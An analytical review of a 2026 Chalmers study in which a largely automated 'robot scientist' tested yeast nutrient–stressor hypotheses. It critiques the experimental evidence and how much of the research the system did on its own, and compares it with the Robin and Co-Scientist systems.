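Caffeine and arginine both affect TORC1, so an interaction between them is unsurprising, but its direction is unexpected. Amino acids generally make TORC1 more active. If caffeine slows growth by inhibiting TORC1 and arginine stimulates it, arginine should reduce caffeine's effect, but it made the effect worse. A less direct mechanism may explain this, but the paper does not propose one. The drug rapamycin also inhibits TORC1, so it could be used to test whether TORC1 is responsible. If it is, arginine should make rapamycin more harmful too. If arginine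 does not, caffeine is probably acting through something else.

The prior knowledge about glutamate and spermine comes from the KEGG database, which connects them through several reactions in the metabolism of glutathione, a small molecule that cells make partly from glutamate and that protects them from oxidation. Brunnsåker and colleagues present the lack of earlier work on the pair as surprising given this connection. But glutamate takes part in so many reactions that it shares pathways with a great many compounds, and a biologist would not expect most of them to interact with it in a growth experiment. The pathway suggests where to look for the missing metabolite. If the effect works through glutathione, the level of glutathione in the cells should change when the robots add glutamate.

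The claim of novelty is plausible here, but it is unclear exactly what is new. The experiment supports the claim that glutamate in the medium makes spermine more toxic to yeast. The software's hypothesis, however, was about glutamate inside the cell, and the experiment does not support it because that level did not rise.

The earlier work on lysine is about gene activity. Brunnsåker and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Erasmus and colleagues, on how yeast adapts to high sugar stress, for the finding that yeast turns down its lysine-related genes under this stress. They add that direct functional links "remain sparse", but they do not say that nobody had tried adding lysine.

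The change in gene activity fits the new result if it leaves stressed yeast short of lysine, because adding more would then help. But slow-growing cells need less of every amino acid, so the genes may be turned down because the cells do not need the lysine, in which case adding it should do nothing. The growth experiment supports a shortage. To test that, the group could compare lysine levels in yeast with and without sucrose, using samples already analysed by mass spectrometry.

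The system does not check whether an interaction is already in the literature. Its database records how deletion strains respond to chemicals, so it would mostly omit experiments that fed ordinary yeast an amino acid under stress. Adam had a similar gap, and when King's group searched the literature by hand, they found good evidence for six of its 20 hypotheses. The 2026 paper describes no comparable search, though it cites earlier work related to each of the three interactions. Confidence in their novelty therefore depends on how thoroughly the researchers know decades of experiments on yeast, amino acids and common chemicals.

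## The follow-up experiment: aminoadipate and formic acid

The software had predicted that glutamate would make yeast less resistant to formic acid. Glutamate protected the yeast instead, and the negative control protected it far better. Brunnsåker and colleagues then used the metabolite measurements from that experiment to choose another compound to test, which led to hypothesis 8, that more aminoadipate inside the cell makes yeast more resistant to formic acid. Hypothesis 8 is the only one of the nine that came from the system's own experiments.

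### Ranking the metabolites

About 40 wells on the plate contained formic acid, and for each one the system had an AUC and a list of metabolite levels. It fitted an elastic net, the kind of regression that had produced the 1,933 hypotheses, but this time to predict growth from the metabolite levels. The metabolites with the largest average coefficients ranked highest.

Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock, so any compound that ranked above it remains untested. The ranking also left out metabolites that the instrument couldn't detect, and the software dropped those missing from more than a third of the samples. Brunnsåker warns in his thesis that mass spectrometry misses a large fraction of a cell's metabolites, so the compound that protected the yeast may not have been ranked at all.

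A high rank is also weak evidence that a metabolite protects yeast. Only the control amino acid had brought growth back almost to normal, so most of the variation in growth was between the control wells and the rest. If the control amino acid happened to double the level of a metabolite that has no effect on growth, the regression would still rank that metabolite near the top, because its level would be highest in the wells that grew best. Faster growth may also be the cause of changes in metabolite levels rather than the result. Adding aminoadipate to fresh yeast was the right way to find out whether it has any effect.

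In a figure caption and the footnote to their summary table, Brunnsåker and colleagues wrongly attribute these data to hypothesis 4, on acetic acid, instead of hypothesis 3, which the text names. The caption and the text also refer readers to a chart of the spermine experiment.

### Aminoadipate on the way to lysine

Aminoadipate resembles glutamate but has one more carbon atom. Yeast makes it as an intermediate on the way to lysine. *Comparative Analyses of Homocitrate Synthase Genes of Ascomycetous Yeasts* lists the enzymes in that study's account of the pathway, which runs as follows:

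| Step | Enzyme |
|---|---|
| 2-oxoglutarate and acetyl-CoA to homocitrate | Lys20 or Lys21 |
| Homocitrate to homoisocitrate | Lys4 |
| Homoisocitrate to 2-oxoadipate | Lys12 |
| 2-oxoadipate to aminoadipate | Aminoadipate aminotransferase |
| Aminoadipate to an aldehyde | Lys2, which Lys5 first has to activate |
| Aldehyde to saccharopine | Lys9 |
| Saccharopine to lysine | Lys1 |

The aminotransferase whose genes Adam had investigated makes aminoadipate using an amino group from glutamate. Extra glutamate could therefore raise aminoadipate levels, which may be why aminoadipate stood out in an experiment on glutamate.

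The cell controls the pathway mainly at its first step, which *Inhibitors of amino acids biosynthesis as antifungal agents* describes as highly regulated and probably the slowest. Aminoadipate from the growth medium enters after that step, so this control does not limit it. Large amounts poison normal yeast because a toxic intermediate builds up as the cells turn aminoadipate into lysine. Strains that lack Lys2 or Lys5 cannot make this conversion, and they survive if given lysine. Geneticists have used aminoadipate to select such mutants since the 1970s.

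The Chalmers reference strain has both enzymes, so the toxicity was predictable. The regression included no information about this toxicity because it used only the levels cells reached without added aminoadipate.

### How formic acid harms yeast

Formic acid is a weak acid, which means that only some of its molecules give up a proton in water. A molecule that has kept its proton can cross the cell membrane, while one that has lost it mostly cannot. The share that can enter depends on the pH of the medium:

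share with proton = 1 / (1 + 10^(pH − 3.74))

The constant 3.74 is the pH at which half the molecules have kept their proton. At that pH, a 10 mM solution contains 5 mM of the protonated form, the one that can enter cells. One pH unit higher it contains about 0.9 mM, and two units higher about 0.1 mM.

The inside of a yeast cell is much less acidic, so nearly every formic acid molecule that gets in releases its proton there. The cell has to pump these protons out. This uses ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of the cell's work, and leaves less energy for growth. *Modifying Yeast Tolerance to Inhibitory Conditions of Ethanol Production Processes* reports that three other weak acids reduced ATP levels by factors of 1.5, 4 and 10.

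About 35% of the world's formic acid goes into silage, where its toxicity keeps fungi and bacteria from spoiling animal feed, according to *Genome-wide search for candidate genes for yeast robustness improvement against formic acid*.

Formic acid is a nuisance for fuel producers who make ethanol from straw or wood. They first break the material down with treatments such as dilute sulfuric acid or hot compressed water, which free sugars for the yeast but also produce formic acid. The genome-wide study gives a typical concentration of about 30 mM in the resulting liquid. As little as 10 to 20 mM can hinder fermentation, according to work cited in *Screening of Non-Saccharomyces cerevisiae Strains for Tolerance to Formic Acid*. The Chalmers robots used 10 mM, at the lower end of this range, but in a simple laboratory medium without the other inhibitors found in treated plant material.

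In *Formate Dehydrogenase Improves the Resistance to Formic Acid and Acetic Acid Simultaneously*, Du, Li and colleagues (2022) developed tolerant yeast more directly. They grew yeast in formate, the form of the acid without its proton, until a more tolerant strain evolved. They then compared gene activity, picked the gene for an enzyme that breaks down formate, and made another strain produce more of that enzyme. The engineered strain tolerated the acid better. A producer could use such a strain, whereas adding aminoadipate to a fermentation tank would poison the yeast. The Chalmers result, if it has a practical use, is more likely to help as a hint about which genes to alter.

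### Rescue on paper and in the well

The robots tested hypothesis 8 on its own plate, with proline as the negative control. The interaction between aminoadipate and formic acid was +7% per mM (p < 0.05), which compounds to 40% at 5 mM and 97% at 10 mM. Proline had no clear effect on resistance, so the summary table lists the effect of aminoadipate as specific. Brunnsåker and colleagues call the result a partial rescue and write that it confirms the hypothesis.

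They add that aminoadipate and formic acid are each "highly toxic" alone, so the result may reflect saturation. This is a serious caveat, as an example with invented AUCs shows:

| | No formic acid | Formic acid |
|---|---|---|
| No aminoadipate | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10 mM aminoadipate | 2 | 0.6 |

Formic acid alone leaves yeast with 15% of its normal growth, and aminoadipate alone leaves 20%. If the two harms were independent, yeast given both would reach 3% of normal growth. It reaches 6%, twice as much, which works out at about +7% per mM. By the statistical definition, aminoadipate has partly rescued the yeast, even though yeast given only formic acid grows more than twice as well as yeast given both.

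The interaction in this example also does not have to mean that anything protected the cells. The robots start every culture with some yeast, which blocks a little light even if it never divides. If those starting cells account for an AUC of 0.6, the measured AUC cannot fall below that, however poisonous the mixture is. The calculation would still give an expected AUC of 0.3, so the result would look like a rescue.

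Aminoadipate improves growth in formic acid outright only if its benefit outweighs its own toxicity. With an interaction of +7% per mM, the two effects cancel out if aminoadipate alone reduces growth by 6.5% per mM, since 0.935 × 1.07 is about 1. At 10 mM, that reduction would compound to a loss of about half of normal growth. "Highly toxic" suggests a loss at least that large, so yeast in formic acid probably did not grow better with aminoadipate than without it.

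An interaction is also symmetrical, so the same number would result if formic acid protected the yeast from aminoadipate. This is quite plausible, because the toxic intermediate builds up when cells process aminoadipate, and cells that formic acid has left short of energy may process less of it.

The measurements inside the cells are also a problem. Hypothesis 8 requires aminoadipate to rise in the cells when the robots add it, but the summary table has a minus sign for the observed change, indicating a fall. Brunnsåker and colleagues do not discuss this. They list only hypotheses 2 to 4 as cases in which the supplement failed to accumulate, so either that list is incomplete or the minus sign is another misprint in a table that has several. If the minus sign is correct, the yeast may have converted aminoadipate faster than it took it in, or the measurement may be wrong because the correction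 for differences in cell material is less reliable for badly poisoned cells. In either case, the experiment would not support the claim that higher aminoadipate inside the cell protects yeast.

The published descriptions of the result vary in strength. In his 2025 thesis, Brunnsåker writes of "an association between aminoadipate and formic acid stress". The 2026 paper's abstract uses the phrase "partial rescue", and its discussion says that the group demonstrated "for the first time that aminoadipate confers resistance". The wording in the thesis fits the evidence best. A second plate with lower doses of both compounds would leave more room for growth to rise or fall and show whether the stronger wording is justified.

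### Mechanisms that nobody has tested

The paper proposes no mechanism for the rescue. If the rescue is real, lysine is the most obvious explanation. *High-Level Production of Lysine in the Yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae* notes that lysine protects various organisms from freezing, oxidation, and heat combined with dryness. In the Chalmers experiments, it protected yeast from concentrated sugar.

Sulfur dioxide, a preservative that also acidifies the cell, is a closer parallel. *Transcriptomic and chemogenomic analyses unveil the essential role of Com2-regulon* found that yeast exposed to it increased the activity of its genes for making lysine. Strains lacking some of those genes were much more sensitive, and adding one gram of lysine per litre (about 7 mM) made sulfur dioxide less toxic. Formic acid might work the same way, but sulfur dioxide also reacts with many molecules in the cell,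 and formic acid does so less.

Alternatively, the yeast may run the aminotransferase reaction backwards and turn aminoadipate into glutamate, which had itself given some protection from formic acid. Or the supplement may act outside the cells by changing the pH of the medium. A rise of one unit from pH 3.74 would cut the amount of formic acid able to enter the cells by more than 80%. The paper's description of the medium includes neither its pH nor a buffer to keep it steady. Aminoadipate would raise the pH if added as a salt but lower it if added as the pure acid.

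The pH may matter even more for the earlier experiment. Most of the labels in Brunnsåker's thesis indicate that the control there was arginine. If it was, and the laboratory used the alkaline form, 10 mM would have neutralised almost all of the formic acid. The regression would then have ranked metabolites by how well they correlated with a change in the medium.

Ordinary experiments could separate these explanations:

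| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lysine protects the yeast | Add lysine instead of aminoadipate | Yeast resists formic acid better |
| Glutamate protects the yeast | Measure glutamate in cells given aminoadipate | Glutamate rises |
| The medium becomes less acidic | Hold the pH constant | The rescue disappears |
| Formic acid reduces the toxicity of aminoadipate | Use a strain without Lys2, and supply lysine | The interaction disappears |
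| Growth has reached its lower limit | Use milder doses | The interaction disappears |

The robots could carry out most of these with little change to their routine. But the system has no step for choosing among them, because its regression proposes compounds, not explanations.

### A hypothesis as a set of states

The Chalmers system stores its hypotheses, plans and results in a graph database so that software can check whether an earlier experiment is relevant to a new hypothesis. This check works only if the hypotheses and results use the same terms.

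Yeast biologists already had a vocabulary for traits, the Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology (APO). An APO record typically lists the type of mutant, the trait, a qualifier such as "increased", and the type of experiment. "Increased" always means compared with normal yeast, and the assumed cause is always a genetic change. APO therefore cannot express the hypothesis that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better, since the cells being compared may have the same genes.

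Gower, Kronström and colleagues, in *Phenotypes and Philosophy*, a conference poster, solved this by describing organism states. A state is a combination of traits that yeast has at a particular time, and a hypothesis links three of them. For arginine and caffeine, S0 is the starting state, S1 is the state with less arginine, and S2 is the state with more resistance. The main statements are:

| Statement | Meaning |
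|---|---|
| S1 ⊑ ∃stateHasObservable.P1 | State S1 includes a trait, P1 |
| P1 ⊑ ∃accumulationOfChemical.arginine | P1 is a level of arginine in the cell |
| P1 ⊑ ∃decreasedComparedTo.Pref1 | That level is lower than the level in S0, called Pref1 |
| S2 ⊑ ∃stateHasObservable.P2 | State S2 includes another trait, P2 |
| P2 ⊑ ∃resistanceToChemical.caffeine | P2 is a level of resistance to caffeine |
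| P2 ⊑ ∃increasedComparedTo.Pref2 | That resistance is higher than in S0, where it is called Pref2 |
| S1 ⊑ ∃implies.S2 | State S1 implies state S2 |

The notation comes from description logic, a family of formal languages for defining concepts. The symbol ⊑ means that everything of the kind on the left is also of the kind on the right, and ∃ means that something has a given relation to at least one thing of a given kind. Because S0 can be any state, the same scheme can compare yeast in two media, two mutants, or one culture before and after treatment.

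"Implies" is the difficult part. The poster suggests this definition, among other possible ones:

∀e ∀t ∃t′ (t < t′ ∧ (T(S1(e), t) → T(S2(e), t′)))

Here e is a yeast culture. According to the formula, whenever a culture is in S1 at a time t, it is in S2 at some later time t′. This captures the order of events but not their cause. The formula would still be true if every culture became resistant to caffeine after ten hours, whatever its arginine level. The definition in the planning agent's prompt avoids this problem because it also requires that S2 not occur without the intervention.

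Brunnsåker and colleagues use statistical analysis, not the database, to assess whether a hypothesis is true. They call their extension of APO "pragmatic" and did not formally evaluate how much it can express. They designed it to also cover combinations of stressors or mutations, though their experiments did not use such combinations.

Software stores a hypothesis by breaking it into short statements of the form "S1, implies, S2", each made up of two items and the relation between them. Together, these statements form the graph. Hypotheses that share a concept, such as the level of arginine in the cell, can link to a single copy of it. The experimental plans and results go into the same database, described using terms from other ontologies. People have to write new conversion files and queries for each new kind of experiment.

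### Genesis-DB, the predecessor

The database builds on a system that Reder, Gower and colleagues developed for the newer robot scientist Genesis (*Genesis-DB*, 2023). They designed the robot to run thousands of cycles of experiments in parallel in tiny chemostats, vessels that keep yeast growing under constant conditions by steadily replacing the medium.

Most laboratory databases are designed for people, who can cope with a renamed column that might make a program fail. Adam and Eve both came to rely on private copies of public databases, because changes to the originals could cause catastrophic errors. Genesis-DB requires all its data to use terms from an ontology. By convention, an ontology's curators mark outdated terms as obsolete instead of deleting them, so older programs can still look up their meanings.

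Reder and colleagues demonstrated the system with published data on how yeast responds to stress. They first loaded only the experiments at 30 °C and used an existing algorithm to infer which genes regulate one another. They then queried the conditions covered so far. None involved heat stress, although three genes in the network were already known to make heat-shock proteins. The group added a plan for a hotter experiment to the database, "conducted" it by loading the published data for 36 °C, and rebuilt the network to include the new data.

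The demonstration used no robot, and its two software "agents" were scripts that people wrote and ran. It showed that a program could find a gap in the data and record a plan to fill it, but not that a program could decide which gaps were worth filling. The 2026 database went further by linking each hypothesis to the relevant experiments and holding results from real robots.

The group had also designed an ontology called RIMBO, described by Gower, for recording changes to a computer model as small patches. A system that revised its own model of yeast after each experiment could use RIMBO to track the revisions. The Chalmers system, in Brunnsåker's words, "does not explicitly update its own models", and the results on formic acid did not change the 1,933 hypotheses or their weights.

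### Proline and formic acid

Hypothesis 9 came from the original rules and regression. It links high proline to low formic acid resistance, so adding proline should make formic acid more harmful. Before planning an experiment, the system searched the database for relevant data. It used SPARQL, a language for querying graphs, in which a simplified version of the question might look like this (the labels are invented):

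```
ASK {
  ?experiment  hasSupplement  proline .
  ?experiment  hasStressor    formic_acid .
}
```

An ASK query returns only yes or no. If the answer is no, the system designs an experiment. Here the answer was yes, because proline had been the negative control in the aminoadipate experiment. A SELECT query then retrieved the data. Proline had not made the yeast less resistant, so Brunnsåker and colleagues lowered the hypothesis's priority for testing. This saved a plate of about 80 wells and 20 hours in Eve.

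Lowering the priority was reasonable, but the data are weak evidence against the hypothesis. The plate was designed to detect a rescue, so it used enough formic acid to stop most growth. Hypothesis 9 predicts that proline reduces growth further, which is hard to detect in yeast that is barely growing. A lower dose of formic acid would have been a fairer test.

The summary table also lists the change in proline inside the cells as inconclusive. If proline never rose, the experiment did not create the state the hypothesis describes. *Genesis* cites the philosopher Pierre Duhem's more general argument that an experiment can never count against one hypothesis alone, only against a group of assumptions together. Here, one of those assumptions is that yeast takes up the added proline and keeps it. Gower writes, more cautiously than the paper, that the old data "partially" answered the hypothesis.

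Reuse of this kind may also be rarer than the example suggests. The software is supposed to choose controls with no link to the trait being tested, so data on controls should mostly concern pairs about which it has no hypothesis. Proline was an exception. The system had linked it to formic acid resistance, so by its own criterion it should not have used proline as a control for formic acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues do not explain the choice. The system may have chosen proline because the rule for hypothesis 8 came from the earlier experiment, not from the search that produced the other rules, and so came without a list of unlinked amino acids.

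## How much of the research the system did by itself

Between June 2025 and October 2026, the group, its university and the press described the Chalmers system in different ways, and sources further from the laboratory generally made bolder claims.

### From preprint to press

The group posted the study as a preprint in June 2025, titled *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*. The claims in its abstract were more modest than the title. Language models would "automate parts of experimental design", the system would work in a "user-defined hypothesis space", and the use of metabolite data to refine a hypothesis was only a proof of concept.

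By the end of October 2025, Brunnsåker and colleagues had given the preprint its present title, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*. They had removed "self-driven" but also all three qualifications. In the new abstract, they listed the partial rescue by aminoadipate among the system's novel findings and concluded that the work "enables a more reliable, machine-driven discovery process". They also changed their description of glutamate and spermine from "antagonistic" to "synergistic", which normally means the opposite. The published figures fit "synergistic". Perhaps the group had first used "antagonistic" loosely, to mean that glutamate worked against growth.

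The group submitted the paper on 12 January 2026 and returned a revised version on 4 April, after peer review. Gower dates the acceptance to 8 May, but the date printed in the journal is 15 May. In the published abstract, Brunnsåker and colleagues no longer claim that the work "enables" a machine-driven discovery process, only that it "demonstrates the potential" for one. Another edit, however, gives the system credit for the discoveries. The preprint had "We validate the system", followed by a list of the resulting interactions, while the published version has "The system identified novel interactions".

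The university's announcement of 30 September uses the words "autonomous" and "closed-loop", but none of the three abstracts describes the system that way. In the announcement, Wik also writes of "minimal human intervention", and Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the study's authors, compares the development to self-driving cars.

Evertiq's *Chalmers AI-robot kan forska helt själv* (2026), from the Swedish electronics press, appeared a day later. The headline means that the robot can do research entirely by itself, but the article describes automating parts of the scientific process, with people setting the priorities. The summary of Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* (2026) describes the system as carrying out the full scientific process "with minimal human input".

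Vazquez (2026) makes the strongest claim in *Investigadores suecos crean un 'científico de IA'*, a Spanish version of the Euronews story, writing that the AI automatically updated or refined the refuted hypotheses for later cycles. Five of the first seven predictions about resistance failed, but this happened only with the one about glutamate and formic acid, which led to another experiment. Vazquez also goes straight from about 2,000 predictions to their evaluation, so a reader could easily conclude that the robots tested them all rather than just eight.

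Evertiq and Vazquez quote only Tiukova and King about the system. Neither article quotes a scientist from outside the study. The bluntest assessment of the system's autonomy comes from Brunnsåker, who wrote most of its code.

### Who did what

Brunnsåker and colleagues list the human tasks during the experiments in a single sentence, but people also made many decisions before and after them. Putting these together gives the following division of labour:

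| Step | Software and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | None | Chose yeast, the databases, the usable traits and the general form of the rules |
| Forming hypotheses | Rule learning and regression produced 1,933 | Built the method and set its parameters |
| Choosing what to test | Software ranked hypotheses by weight | Limited the tests to pairs of a stressor and a nutrient |
| Designing experiments | GPT-4o wrote several plans and picked one | Wrote the prompts and described the laboratory's limits |
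| Checking safety | GPT-4o considered safety when picking a plan | Reviewed every final plan |
| Preparing materials | A robot filled the plates | Made the stock solutions and the reference extract |
| Growing and sampling yeast | Robots did nearly all of it | Carried some plates between machines |
| Measuring metabolites | AutonoMS ran the mass spectrometer | Set some parameters |
| Moving files | Software passed most instructions along | Copied scripts and data between machines that shared no network |
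| Analysing results | Software estimated the effects and wrote a summary | Chose the statistical methods |
| Interpreting results | GPT-4o suggested some mechanisms | Proposed explanations, judged what was new and wrote the paper |
| Following up | Regression ranked metabolites, and a database search found old data | Unclear |

People did most of their thinking before the first plate or after the last one. In between, they mainly carried things, copied files and approved plans.

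The last row is unclear because Brunnsåker and colleagues do not explain who or what chose the formic acid experiment for a follow-up. The same regression could have been run on the data from any of the first seven plates. Lysine, for example, had also acted in the opposite direction to the prediction, and its effect was much more specific. If a researcher looked over the results and picked formic acid, a person made the one decision that turned a list of experiments into a cycle. The case for autonomy is stronger if a rule in the software picked it, but the paper gives no such rule.

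The researchers' statements of who contributed what do not settle how much the system did by itself. In his thesis, Brunnsåker states that he "conceived and designed the experimental designs", performed the experiments and analysed the data, all of which the system is supposed to have done. These are stock phrases, and someone who builds and runs a machine can fairly claim to have performed its experiments. The journal's list also credits three people with the investigation and two with the formal analysis. The paper's declaration on the use of AI in writing it covers only grammar and clarity.

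### The case that people supplied no ideas

Brunnsåker and colleagues argue that "no intellectual input is needed" from people once they have defined the system's scope and limitations. In the same sentence, the researchers concede that the workflow "is not fully automated". Both statements can be true if the remaining manual work is physical or administrative.

The Chalmers system did much of the research by itself. Once the scope was fixed, a program found the rules, GPT-4o chose the doses and other software calculated whether growth had changed. People carried plates between machines, but this had no influence on what was in the wells. Human scientists also depend on technicians, suppliers and safety officers, and usually still get the credit for their ideas. The group thinks that custom robots or a better laboratory layout could eliminate the carrying, and that software to schedule the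 whole process would make a future version "truly autonomous".

King has distinguished between the intellectual work and the physical handling for more than twenty years. When his first robot scientist appeared in 2004, he said there was "no human intellectual input" in the design of its experiments or the interpretation of its data, according to *Researchers Create Robot Scientist*. At the time, people still moved the plates in and out of the incubators.

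The significance of the claim depends on what counts as scope. In the 2026 study, the scope included the organism, the strain, the growing time, the kind of hypothesis, the meaning of "implies" in the prompt and the statistical test. The software chose an amino acid, a stressor, a control and some doses from a space too large for a person to search by hand. Those are real scientific choices, but a biologist given a project with the rest already decided would be filling in the details of somebody else's research programme.

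The researchers also interpreted the results. The software's summary could report that arginine made caffeine more harmful, but it was the researchers who suggested, in the paper's discussion, that this works through TORC1, and who judged that nobody had characterised the interaction before. GPT-4o did propose mechanisms for the hypotheses, but they made little use of them. So the claim that the system did the research by itself holds, at most, for the steps between setting the scope and getting a statistical result, as it did for Adam.

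The paper does not report how many plans the safety reviewer rejected or changed. If there were none, the review had no effect on the science, but if the reviewer lowered a dose or swapped a compound, a person designed part of that experiment. A log of every human intervention and the reason for it would be simple to keep and would settle most of the argument over how much the system did by itself.

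According to Wik, King and Tiukova both stress that autonomous AI will "for now" augment scientists by taking on more of the routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. King considers people essential for setting priorities, interpreting the broader significance of results and overseeing the ethics. Brunnsåker, in a summary of his thesis for general readers, calls the aim "a powerful partner" and leaves creativity, intuition and the choice of questions to people. These descriptions fit the table above much better than the announcement's headline does. They are also in tension with the claim about intellectual input, since setting priorities and interpreting results are a large part of the intellectual work in science.

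### Why a person approved every plan

The immediate reason was the laboratory's safety regulations, which required a manual check before a plan went any further, even though GPT-4o had already considered safety when choosing between plans.

Brunnsåker writes that a language model's proposals need careful validation, and often human oversight, before anyone acts on them. He also warns that automation brings particular risks when opaque models make decisions without human oversight, and gives parts of this workflow as an example. The agent that selects the plans is a weak substitute for a human reviewer because it is the same model that wrote them.

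The danger in these experiments was probably small. The supplements were mostly ordinary amino acids, the wells held tiny volumes, and the robots could dispense only stocks that people had already prepared. This limit on what GPT-4o could use may have protected the laboratory more than the review did. People had also restricted the chemicals in the inositol study, when they dropped the hypotheses about bleomycin. Review would matter far more for a system that could order its own chemicals or alter the genes of the organisms it grew.

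Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that additional agents could take over the review by querying chemical safety databases and checking plans against the laboratory's internal rules, which they describe as an area of active development. In his earlier thesis, Brunnsåker was more confident, writing that the remaining human steps "are easily automated if need be". The later, more cautious wording seems more accurate. Software can readily look up a single compound, but some hazards arise only when compounds are mixed. Bleach and acid, for example, are both common in laboratories and release chlorine gas when combined. A database may well list that pair, but it is less likely to cover the unusual combinations that a language model in a discovery system is meant to propose.

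A human reviewer also makes it clearer who is responsible if something goes wrong. Brunnsåker notes that black-box models make it harder to assign responsibility for errors. The paper's seven authors all agreed to be held accountable for the work, which GPT-4o cannot do.

### Whether the loop was closed

If closing the loop means using the results of one experiment to determine the next, the Chalmers system did so once, when the formic acid data led to the test of aminoadipate. The proline hypothesis could count as a second case, since existing results led the system to postpone an experiment. The weights that selected the first seven experiments came from older data, so none of those seven plates depended on the results of another.

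The stricter standard in *Virtual cells* also requires the results to change a model that affects a later decision. The follow-up arguably meets it, because the regression on the formic acid data was a new model and picked the next compound. However, the group fitted that model to a single plate, used it for one choice, and did not update it with the aminoadipate results. The model behind the 1,933 hypotheses never changed.

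Eve's 2019 work on the diauxic shift met this standard more fully, although it was less automated. The word "autonomous" tends to obscure the difference between automation and closure.

Members of the group disagree about the term "closed-loop". Tiukova told the press that the robot scientist refines its own knowledge in what Evertiq renders as a closed feedback system. Gower defines robot scientists as closed-loop systems and describes the study as an end-to-end demonstration of "autonomous hypothesis generation and experimentation". But Brunnsåker writes that the autonomy of such systems "is limited" and that they make too little use of feedback from experiments. He thinks a truly closed-loop system would have to learn much more from its failures and reason better under uncertainty.

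Learning from failure need not be complicated. Suppose the system began by giving equal odds to two possibilities: that its hypotheses predict the right direction 70% of the time, or that they do no better than a coin toss. Two of the five significant interactions went the predicted way. The chance of exactly that result is 13% if the hypotheses are 70% accurate and 31% if they are coin tosses. The updated probability that they are 70% accurate is therefore

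0.13 / (0.13 + 0.31) ≈ 0.30

The probability that the weights are useful has dropped from 50% to 30%. (The starting odds are invented, but the results are real.) A system that made this calculation would have less reason to trust its weights, and might use its next plates to test randomly chosen pairs as a check on them.

The problem extends beyond Chalmers. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review posted a month before the university's announcement, describes the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal" across the field. It contrasts biology with mathematics and program search, where software can check a candidate solution almost as soon as it produces one, at negligible cost. A biological test is slow and expensive, and its result is only partly informative. The result from the aminoadipate plate, for example, was consistent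 with several explanations.

The review proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis. The Chalmers database already contains such a record. The group also let software rank the hypotheses and pick from the top, which gave it more of the choice than the review recommends, although the ranking does not yet change when its predictions fail.

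## How the Chalmers system compares with other AI systems that test biological hypotheses

On 19 May 2026, four days after the Chalmers paper was accepted, Nature published studies of two other AI systems whose biological hypotheses had been tested in a laboratory: Robin, from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, and Co-Scientist, from Google. Both generate their hypotheses with language models that read the scientific literature. In a third system, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments that were run in a Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory.

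### Drugs for macular degeneration

FutureHouse used Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents. Crow reviewed the literature, which led Robin to propose boosting phagocytosis, the process by which certain cells at the back of the eye swallow debris. Falcon assessed candidate drugs, and people tested ten of them on cultured cells. Finch analysed the data and found that the compound Y-27632 increased phagocytosis.

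Based on this result, Robin proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells, which showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It raised phagocytosis to 1.89 times the level in untreated cells, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates* (2026). Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, so the second round refined the first idea. In an update from May 2026, Rodriques and colleagues add another candidate, the experimental drug KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

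FutureHouse and outside observers disagree about how autonomous Robin is, as they might about the Chalmers system. Rodriques and colleagues write that people did the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". In a commentary republished by Stuff, a dean of computing at RMIT University notes that the researchers overrode several of Robin's suggested experiments and that Finch relied heavily on prompts written by people. The dean also gives different figures for the first round, saying that Robin proposed 30 drugs and people tested five of them.

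The rise in ABCA1 does not show that ABCA1 caused the extra phagocytosis. Blocking ABCA1 and repeating the treatment would test that. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes more generally that an assay shows whether a result occurred but does not test the language model's explanation for it. The Chalmers design has an advantage here because every experiment checks one link in the explanation by measuring whether the level of the supplement rose inside the cells. In three of the first seven experiments, growth changed but this check did not support the explanation.

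### Leukaemia drugs chosen by tournament

A scientist using Co-Scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. Agents built on Google's Gemini models then search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs. Each win or loss changes a hypothesis's Elo rating, a score used to rank chess players. Under the usual chess formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons.

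Co-Scientist's ratings come from a language model's judgments of hypotheses, whereas the weights in the Chalmers system come from measurements of yeast. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a search guided by an internal judge, with no calculation of how well each hypothesis explains the data. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues report that ratings kept rising as the system spent more time on a problem. They also asked experts to rank its output against that of three ordinary language models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but this is a very small lead, since random ranking would give each of the four systems an average of 2.5.

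The laboratory tests are better evidence. Co-Scientist searched a list of approved drugs for ones that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and gave oncologists its 30 best candidates. The oncologists picked five, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells. One was binimetinib, a melanoma drug that had already shown limited benefit in a trial on leukaemia patients who had been through many treatments.

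The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts selected the top three for testing, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that it was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against a line of non-leukaemic blood cells. The figures for all five lines are less encouraging:

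| Cell line | KIRA6 needed for half the maximum inhibition (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemic comparison) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

In two of the four leukaemia lines, a dose strong enough to harm the cancer substantially would harm the comparison cells more. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best on the most primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, a hypothesis they formed after seeing the data.

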